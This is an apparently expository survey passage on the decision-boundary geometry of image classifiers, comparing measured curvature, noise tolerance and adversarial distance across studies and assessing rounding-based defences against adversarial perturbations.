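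For each image, Paiton and colleagues first searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the label. They then searched for the smallest one perpendicular to the first, then the smallest perpendicular to both, and so on until they had 50. Every altered image had to stay within the permitted range of pixel values. Earlier studies enforced this limit by clipping the values afterwards, which changes a perturbation's direction. When Paiton and colleagues applied clipping to 100 images of handwritten digits, no pair of perturbations remained exactly perpendicular.

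The table, calculated from the accuracies in their paper, shows how many of the 100 images changed label within a given ℓ2 distance along the first and tenth directions. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Distance | Ordinary, 1st | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
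| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, the distance to another label along the tenth direction was typically only about twice the distance along the first. The distances grew slowly and smoothly up to the fiftieth direction. Even at the fiftieth, the perturbations for the ordinary network were hard to see.

These results don't fit a linear classifier. With ten classes, a linear classifier has only nine independent normals, and no direction perpendicular to all of them reaches a boundary, so an exact search would find at most nine directions. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every CIFAR-10 image. Their search is not exact, and it could find more than nine directions even for a linear classifier, because an error in one direction lets later ones keep a component along a normal. But the distances to the boundary along those later directions would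 then grow quickly.

Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random directions within each subspace and measured the distance to the boundary along each. These distances also grew smoothly as they added dimensions. The boundary was much farther away between the chosen directions than along them for only a few images. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions. This contradicts earlier hypotheses that adversarial examples are isolated points and that sharp spikes in the boundary cause them.

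The distances between the chosen directions may be somewhat too low on average, because Paiton and colleagues included a direction only if its boundary point was a valid image. For the ordinary network, as few as 40% of the directions met this condition. They expect better search methods to change the numbers but not the conclusions.

### Curvature in chosen and random subspaces

Paiton and colleagues made their main curvature measurements on versions of ResNet-50 with ELU units, using 50 of the images and ten directions for each image. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The mean curvature tended to be negative for the ordinary network near natural images, which agrees with the findings of Fawzi and colleagues.

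The boundary was much more curved within the subspaces the search found than within random ones, as one would expect if it bends sharply in only a few directions. Suppose ten principal curvatures equal 5 and the other 3,061 are zero. A random direction has only a small component along each curved direction, so the curvature along it averages 50/3,071, or about 0.016. A search for nearby boundaries can find the curved directions themselves.

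The perpendicular directions may reach different parts of the boundary, which could explain how so many of them reach it even though it tends to bend away from the image. If several broad bulges extend towards the image from different sides, the boundary can have negative curvature at the nearest point on each bulge even though another label is close in many directions. Some of the bulges may belong to different classes, since the 50 directions lead to several classes.

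These bulges could reduce the network's tolerance of random noise. If the boundary is flat and 0.1 away from a CIFAR-10 image, noise needs a length of about 2.6 to change the label with a probability of 1.5%. The part of that noise within a 50-dimensional subspace has about √(50/3,072), or 13%, of its length, which is 0.33. In the ordinary network, the boundary is closer than this along the tenth direction for at least 89 of the 100 images. If another label surrounded the image at that distance within the subspace, and the rest of the noise had no effect, the network would tolerate much less noise than the √d law predicts. Testing random noise on full images would show whether this happens, but Paiton and colleagues did not do this.

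### Checking the formulas

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong. They tested those formulas and their own method on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1 divided by the radius. Their method, which describes the boundary near a point as the graph of a function, was correct to within rounding error. Poole and colleagues' formula gave small errors, and a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis gave very large ones.

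The error in the first formula is harmless. In every test, it equals the error from counting the zero eigenvalue along the normal as a principal curvature. On a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, for example, nine values are correct and the tenth is 0 instead of 1, so the average error is 0.1. For a CIFAR-10 image, the extra zero would change the mean curvature by 0.03%.

More seriously, the second formula as written builds P from the gradient without first scaling the gradient to length 1, so P does not remove the part along the normal. The 2017 paper by Fawzi and colleagues prints the same expression, but its curvatures are sound if the code scaled the gradient. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier work may have computed the right values. They also found negative mean curvature, so at least the sign of the earlier result is unlikely to have come from a faulty formula.

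### The effect of adversarial training

Adversarial training moved the boundary much farther away. The median distance along the first direction rose from just over 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1, while accuracy on clean images fell from 95.3% to 90.8%. A network can therefore become much less vulnerable along these directions without a large loss of accuracy, if it learns to use them differently. This is compatible with the findings of Jetley and colleagues, who considered defences that suppress the directions but leave the network's response to the remaining ones unchanged.

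Training also made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The flattening was greater near adversarial examples, where the ordinary network's boundary had been more curved. It was smaller in random subspaces than in those found by the search.

The √d law depends on the boundary's curvature multiplied by its distance, because noise must be larger to reach a more distant boundary. Lower curvature therefore doesn't guarantee that bending matters less for random noise. If adversarial training makes r_2* six times as large and halves the mean curvature, the product triples, so bending affects the noise tolerance more than before. Testing the law on an adversarially trained network would require measuring both curvature and distance for the same images.

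Adversarial training also increased the variety of classes near an image. The mix of nearby classes became more even for eight of the ten original classes in ResNet-50 and for six in WideResNet-70-16. More rival classes nearby would slightly offset the gain in noise tolerance from a larger r_2*.

Training method affected distance and curvature more than architecture did. The two ordinary networks had similar distances, and the larger adversarially trained network had somewhat greater distances than the smaller one. The evidence for curvature in the larger network is thin because it comes from ten images, with eight directions for each. Tests on handwritten digits with five differently initialised networks gave broadly the same pattern, although the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits.

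### The size of the boundary

Another kind of measurement estimates the boundary's total size. In an input space of d dimensions, the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, and its size in those dimensions is called its volume, like the area of a surface in three-dimensional space. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate this volume by drawing random points and using a fast attack to count how many lie within a very small distance of the boundary. If that distance is small enough, the share of such points is proportional to the boundary's volume.

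They compared networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. In convolutional networks, a smaller volume was associated with higher accuracy. The relationship was less consistent in fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

A boundary's volume can reveal small-scale roughness that has little effect on tolerance to random noise. Replacing a flat boundary with fine zigzags at 45° increases its volume by 41%. If the zigzags are shallow compared with r_2*, the boundary still satisfies the LAF condition and the noise tolerance barely changes. The method does not measure curvature, though Burfitt and colleagues suggest that comparing layers of different thickness could do so.

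### Which networks have been measured?

| Source | Networks | Images | Treatment of corners | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues | LeNet, NiN | CIFAR-10 | Finite differences | Principal curvatures |
| Fawzi and colleagues | CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 | ImageNet | Finite differences | Mean curvature, estimated at the image |
| Jetley and colleagues | NiN, AlexNet and others | Digits, CIFAR, ImageNet | Finite differences | Shared directions |
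| Poole and colleagues | Random networks | Random inputs | Smooth tanh units | Largest and smallest curvatures |
| Paiton and colleagues | ResNet-50, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | ELU units | Distances and principal curvatures |

These studies computed full sets of principal curvatures only for photographs with at most 3,072 values, about a fiftieth as many as a common ImageNet input. The strongest tests of random noise used VGG-19 on full-size images, for which there is only a rough estimate of the mean curvature. None of the studies measured a vision transformer, so it isn't yet known whether ViT-B/16 tolerated more salt-and-pepper noise because its boundary is more distant, because its boundary is flatter or because it is sensitive to different directions.

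## What can tolerance of random noise say about the nearest error?

If the boundary near an image is flat, the share of noisy copies that a classifier gets wrong determines the distance to the nearest error. This rule holds approximately for real networks, so a noise test gives a useful estimate of that distance. The test can't guarantee it, because errors can lie very close to an image in a region that random noise almost never hits.

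### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. As before, the noise's component along the boundary normal also has standard deviation σ. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, the error rate with a flat boundary is μ = Φ(−r_2*/σ). Solving for the distance gives the half-space conversion:

r_2* = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

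Rearranging the earlier rule σ = r_2*/z gives the distance to the nearest error, r_2* = σz, where z = −Φ⁻¹(μ). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23. The noise has a typical length of σ√d, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 39 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values. A typical noisy copy of the ImageNet photograph is therefore almost 170 times as far from the original as the nearest error is.

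| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Predicted distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |

Lowering the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme case. Even at σ = 0.6, the nearest error can be more than 5 away only if the error rate is below 10⁻¹⁵. On ImageNet, a change of length 5 is almost invisible.

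Ford and colleagues assume that noise never changes an image's true label. If the classifier gets the original image right, it therefore makes an error on a noisy copy exactly when its predicted label changes.

### What the isoperimetric inequality bounds

The conversion needs a flat boundary, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related bound for error regions of any shape. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of an image's noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). The median equals this limit when the errors fill a half-space. Any other error region containing the same fraction of noisy copies has at least as large a fraction within any given distance of it.

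The theorem limits the distance to the nearest error from the noisy copies, not from the clean image, which can be much farther from an error. Suppose a classifier is right within a distance of 5.7 of a CIFAR-10 photograph and wrong everywhere beyond. With σ = 0.1, noise lengths cluster around 5.5, so only about 1% of the noisy copies are errors. The median noisy copy is 0.16 from an error, within the theorem's limit of 0.23, but the clean photograph is 5.7 from one.

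The clean image can also be much closer to an error than the conversion predicts. A ball of errors with radius 1 could come within 0.02 of the same photograph without affecting the error rate, because all its points are within 2.02 of the photograph and the noise is almost never shorter than 5. An error rate of 1% is therefore compatible with a nearest error at a distance of 0.02 or 5.7.

The inequality matters for a classifier that regularly receives noisy images, for example from a poor camera. If the classifier misclassifies 1% of these images at σ = 0.1, an attacker can make it misclassify at least half of the noisy images with perturbations no longer than 0.23.

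### Comparing predictions with attacks

Ford and colleagues tested the conversion on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they measured the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack takes repeated steps in the direction that most increases the network's loss, and moves the image back whenever it goes beyond a permitted distance. Most results lay close to the straight line the conversion predicts. However, each point on their chart is the median of 50 images, which hides much of the variation, and the search stopped at a distance of 1.

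They also tested the isoperimetric limit by running the attack on 1,000 noisy copies of each image. For all five networks, the median distance to the nearest error found was close to the maximum the inequality allows for that error rate. This suggests that the error regions near noisy images behave much like half-spaces.

Two individual pictures show how far a single prediction can be off.

| | CIFAR-10 picture | ImageNet picture of a panda |
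|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Wrong label | frog | miniature poodle |
| Share of noisy copies with that label | 0.21% | 0.1% |
| Published prediction | 0.081 | 0.246 |
| Distance found by attack | 0.159 | 0.189 |

The first prediction doesn't match its error rate. An error rate of 0.21% converts to a distance of 0.115, while 2.1% converts to 0.081, so one of the published figures may have a misplaced decimal point. The attack had to go 1.4 times as far as predicted if the published rate is right, and twice as far if the published prediction is right. For the panda, the attack found an error about a quarter closer than predicted.

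Both searches targeted a specific wrong label. When Ford and colleagues allowed any wrong label for the panda, the attack found "indri" (a kind of lemur) at a distance of only 0.024, a tenth of the distance predicted for "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat at that distance, 38% of the noisy copies would be labelled "indri". The paper does not report the actual rate, so the conversion may have failed badly here, or noise may have produced "indri" very often.

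### Training against noise and against attacks

If noise tolerance and worst-case distance both depend on how far away the boundary is, training that improves one should improve the other. Ford and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 with both adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise. Noise training increased the tolerated σ more, while adversarial training increased the worst-case distance more. The adversarially trained network also departed furthest from the half-space line. Its nearest errors were farther away than its noise tolerance implied, so a noise test alone would underestimate its worst-case distance.

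The table shows accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five strengths of each kind of damage. The noise training in the last column used σ up to 0.1.

| Damage | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Lower contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

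Both kinds of training made networks more robust to impulse noise, although neither used it, but less robust to lower contrast. Lowering the contrast moves an image in one specific direction, towards grey, so a network can withstand random noise well and still be sensitive to a loss of contrast.

Saving the noisy images as JPEG files removed most of the gain from noise training on ImageNet. JPEG compression rounds an image's frequency components instead of its pixels. Noise training raised an Inception v3 network's accuracy under impulse noise from 38.0% to 66.4% when Ford and colleagues added the noise directly, but only from 34.7% to 37.7% on the compressed files that come with the ImageNet-C benchmark. The compression errors are barely visible, but they did far more damage than random noise of the same size should. Hendrycks and Dietterich also used the compressed files, so ResNet-50's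 poor result under impulse noise may partly reflect compression.

### Two thousand samples

Random noise can also miss a nearby error completely. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, analyse noise drawn from an ℓ2 ball of radius a around an image near a flat boundary. They prove that

P(the label changes) ≤ ½ · (1 − r_2*²/a²)^(d/2)

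For noise ten times as long as r_2*, this limit is about one in ten million for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The normal approximation gives an actual probability of about one in 70 million. For an ImageNet photograph, the probability is below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

The probability that noise changes the label falls exponentially with d only if the noise's length stays a fixed multiple of r_2* as d grows. If the length is √d times r_2*, the noise changes the label about 16% of the time whenever d is large. The theorem therefore agrees with the half-space conversion, which uses noise long enough to cause some errors and then calculates the distance to the nearest error.

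Sutton and colleagues also show how a classifier can be accurate, stable under random noise and easy to attack at the same time. In one example, the images of two classes fill two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.1 apart, and a flat boundary runs halfway between the centres. In 10,000 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies close to the plane through its centre parallel to the boundary, so nearly every image is on the correct side of the boundary but only about 0.05 from it. Random noise of length 2.5, 50 times that distance, changes about 3% of labels in 10,000 dimensions and almost none in 150,528.

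The gap disappears if each class fills half of a single ball and the flat faces touch. The images' typical distance from the boundary then shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows, and noise of length 1 changes about a quarter of the labels, however high the dimension. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random sampling misses the nearby errors because of a margin between the images and the boundary.

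The experiments used small convolutional networks that each separated two classes, plus two standard ImageNet networks. The attack computed the direction of steepest increase in the loss once, at the original image, and followed it in a straight line until the predicted label changed. For each image where the attack succeeded, the team drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball with a radius several times the length of the attack's perturbation. The table shows results on test images; those for the small networks are medians over a set of class pairs.

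| Images | Fooled by the attack | Changed by at least one draw at 5 times the attack's length | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 90% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Clothing pairs | 53% | 13% | 57% |
| Traffic-sign pairs | 77% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94% | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97% | – | 1.4% |

The 41% for CIFAR-10 is surprisingly high. If the attack had found the true distance to a flat boundary, 2,000 draws of noise at ten times that distance would change the label of about one image in 35,000. But the attack gives only an upper limit on the distance, because it follows a straight line that may not be the shortest route to the boundary. If the boundary were flat and at about 60% of the distance the attack found, half of the images would change label at least once.

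Two of the published examples fit this explanation. For a picture of a cat, the attack needed a perturbation of length 1.94 to change the label. Random noise of length 19.4 changed it in 83 of 2,000 draws, which the conversion turns into a distance of 0.61. For an aeroplane, the attack needed a length of 0.39, and the conversion gives 0.20 from 4 failures in 2,000 draws. Both converted distances are shorter than the attack's, which suggests that there are closer errors than the ones it found. A boundary that curves around the image would produce the same pattern, so only a stronger attack could confirm that the closer errors exist.

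For many other images, none of the 2,000 draws changed the label. With 95% confidence, noise of this size changes the label of such an image less than 0.15% of the time. If the boundary is flat, the result also gives a minimum distance to it, equal to 2.97 standard deviations of the noise's component along the normal. For noise ten times as long as the attack, that minimum is 54% of the attack's length on CIFAR-10 but only 8% on ImageNet. If the boundary is not flat, the result sets no minimum distance, and in either case it sets no maximum.

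The same 2,000 draws can support a guarantee about a different classifier, built by randomised smoothing. This classifier adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and returns the label that the network gives most often. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if at most a fraction μ of the noisy copies receive another label, the majority label stays the same for every perturbation shorter than −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the network's boundary. Zero failures in 2,000 Gaussian draws at σ = 0.1 would guarantee a radius of 0.30 with 95% confidence.

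Sutton and colleagues argue that certifying robustness with random noise takes exponentially many samples, because so few samples change the label. This is a good objection to using noise to search for a network's errors. It is weaker against smoothing, because the guarantee for the majority label doesn't depend on finding any errors.

They also trained CIFAR-10 networks on random noise and concluded that this gave little protection against attacks and greatly reduced accuracy. Averaged over nine pairs of classes, training on uniform noise of up to 0.5 in either direction lowered test accuracy from 93% to 89%. The average successful attack on these networks had a length of 0.82, compared with 0.91 for ordinary networks. For networks trained on weaker noise of up to 0.1, the average length was 0.51.

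These results seem to contradict those of Ford and colleagues, whose ImageNet network lost less than two points of accuracy on clean images after training with σ up to 0.4. The attacks may explain part of the disagreement. If noise training makes the loss smoother, the direction in which it increases fastest may point more directly at the boundary, and an attack that uses this direction only once becomes more efficient. The boundary could then appear to move closer when it has not. PGD recomputes the direction at every step, so this bias should affect it less.

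### Limits that apply to every classifier

Some limits on robustness don't depend on how a classifier works. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, consider all the images that a given number of pixels and bits can represent. They call a class interesting if it contains at least one of these images but no more than half of them. At most one class can contain more than half.

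Two images are neighbours in their proof if they differ in a single value. Any set that contains at most half of the images has so many neighbours outside it that most of its members must lie near its edge. For an image with d values, fewer than a share s of the images in an interesting class can keep their label under every change to

2 + √(½ · ln(2/s)) · √d

values. With d = 150,528 and s = 1%, this is about 633 values, or 0.4% of the image. So in any interesting class, an attacker who may change 633 values can alter the label of more than 99% of the images.

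Dai and Gifford describe a classifier that shows the limit can't be much stricter. It labels each image dark or bright by the sum of its pixel values. In at least one of these two classes, half or more of the images keep their label however 46 of their pixel values are changed.

Bit depth affects the Euclidean length of the change but not the number of values changed. The table gives the ℓ2 limit for the same image size and s = 1%, on a scale from 0 to 1.

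| Bits per value | ℓ2 limit |
|---|---|
| 4 | 25 |
| 6 | 15 |
| 8 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 3.3 |

With unlimited bits, a change of length 3.3 is enough regardless of the number of pixels. On a coarser grid, the proof has to allow extra length for moving from a permitted image to a point between the levels and back. The limit is higher at low bit depths partly because the grid no longer contains very small changes, so a higher limit doesn't mean that rounding makes a photograph safer.

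These limits give every possible image equal weight, and almost all possible images look like television static. Natural photographs are such a tiny share that a classifier's labels for all of them could stay the same under much larger changes without contradicting the theorem. The limits also don't explain the attacks found in practice. The errors near the panda were 0.024 and 0.189 away, much closer than the limit of 6.3 for an 8-bit image.

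*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) instead derives limits from the distribution of the real data. For two equally common classes, it pairs images from one class with images from the other that are within the attacker's reach. Because the attacker can replace one image in a pair with the other, no classifier can be right about both under attack, even if it makes no errors on unaltered images. But if real photographs of different classes are seldom that close together, the limit is weak, and a robust classifier may be possible even if nobody knows how to train one.

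### Rounding as a defence

Even saving an image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds away an adversarial perturbation of 0.1 grey level per value, but an attacker who expects this can change a tenth of the values by one full level instead. That change survives the rounding and, if all the weights have the same size, has the same effect on a linear score.

Coarser rounding moves the image a long way but barely changes its distance from the boundary. With Δ = 32, the rounding error of an ImageNet photograph is about 3,600 grey levels long, but under the uniform-noise model its component along the boundary normal is typically only 9. If the original photograph was 31 grey levels from a flat boundary, as in the earlier example with r_∞* = 0.1, the rounded one is usually between 22 and 40 away.

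The attacker's change must still alter the rounded values to have any effect, but rounding can also enlarge it. With levels at 96 and 128, a value of 111 rounds to 96 and a value of 113 rounds to 128, so a change of 2 across the midpoint becomes a change of 32.

Suppose the values in the photograph are spread evenly between the rounding levels. About one value in 32, or 4,704 in total, is then close enough to a midpoint that a change of one grey level in the harmful direction makes it round to a different level. After rounding, these values change by a total of 4,704 × 32 = 150,528 grey levels, the same as if the attacker had changed every value by one grey level without rounding. But the attacker's perturbation has a length of only √4,704 ≈ 69 grey levels instead of 388. For a linear classifier with weights of equal size, rounding therefore lets a perturbation less than one-fifth as long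 have the same effect.

Early tests missed the errors that remain after rounding because rounding interferes with gradient-based attacks. A small change in a pixel value usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack has no direction to follow.

In 2018, Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed feature squeezing, which compares a network's output for an image with its outputs for simplified copies, including one with fewer colour levels, and flags the image as an attack if the outputs differ too much. An early version of the proposal had appeared before Warren He and colleagues showed in 2017 that an attacker who takes the check into account can evade it.

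Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found in 2018 that bit-depth reduction and several other published defences only hid the gradient. Their attack rounds the image when it computes the network's output, but replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. The simplest approximation treats rounding as if it left the value unchanged.

Ford and colleagues later tested these defences in Gaussian noise, where a hidden gradient makes no difference, and found no improvement from any of them. The half-space model predicts this for bit-depth reduction, since rounding adds its own error to the noise and does not move the boundary. A noise test is therefore an easy way to check a proposed defence. If a defence is reported to increase the worst-case distance but does not increase noise tolerance, the attack may have failed to find the errors.

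Ravikumar and colleagues, whose 2020 study measured accuracy at different bit depths, allowed for rounding in their own attacks. They report that rounding the input makes it much harder to fool one network with perturbations designed for another. Rounding adds less protection than this suggests, because the shortest perturbations rarely transfer even without it. When two ResNet-18 networks differed only in their random starting weights, 5.5% of the DeepFool perturbations that fooled one also fooled the other, compared with 90% of the longer ones from PGD. An attacker with access to the rounded network can also design perturbations for it directly, without relying on transfer.

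The bit-plane method of Addepalli and colleagues, also from 2020, avoids hidden gradients because it uses rounded images only during training. Gradient attacks work normally on the finished network, so any added robustness they measure must come from a change in the network itself.

Rounding can give protection when few values lie near a midpoint. Handwritten digits are mostly black or white, and a network can resist small changes to them by learning to treat every pixel as one or the other. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues observed in 2018 that a well-known adversarially trained digit network seems to do this. Ford and colleagues found that the same network did worse than an ordinary one in random noise. Its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network, with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, and 27.5%, compared with 81.4%, with pepper noise at a rate of 20%. A threshold at 0.5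 would explain much of the loss in Gaussian noise, because this noise pushes about 5% of black pixels past the threshold, which the network then treats as fully white.
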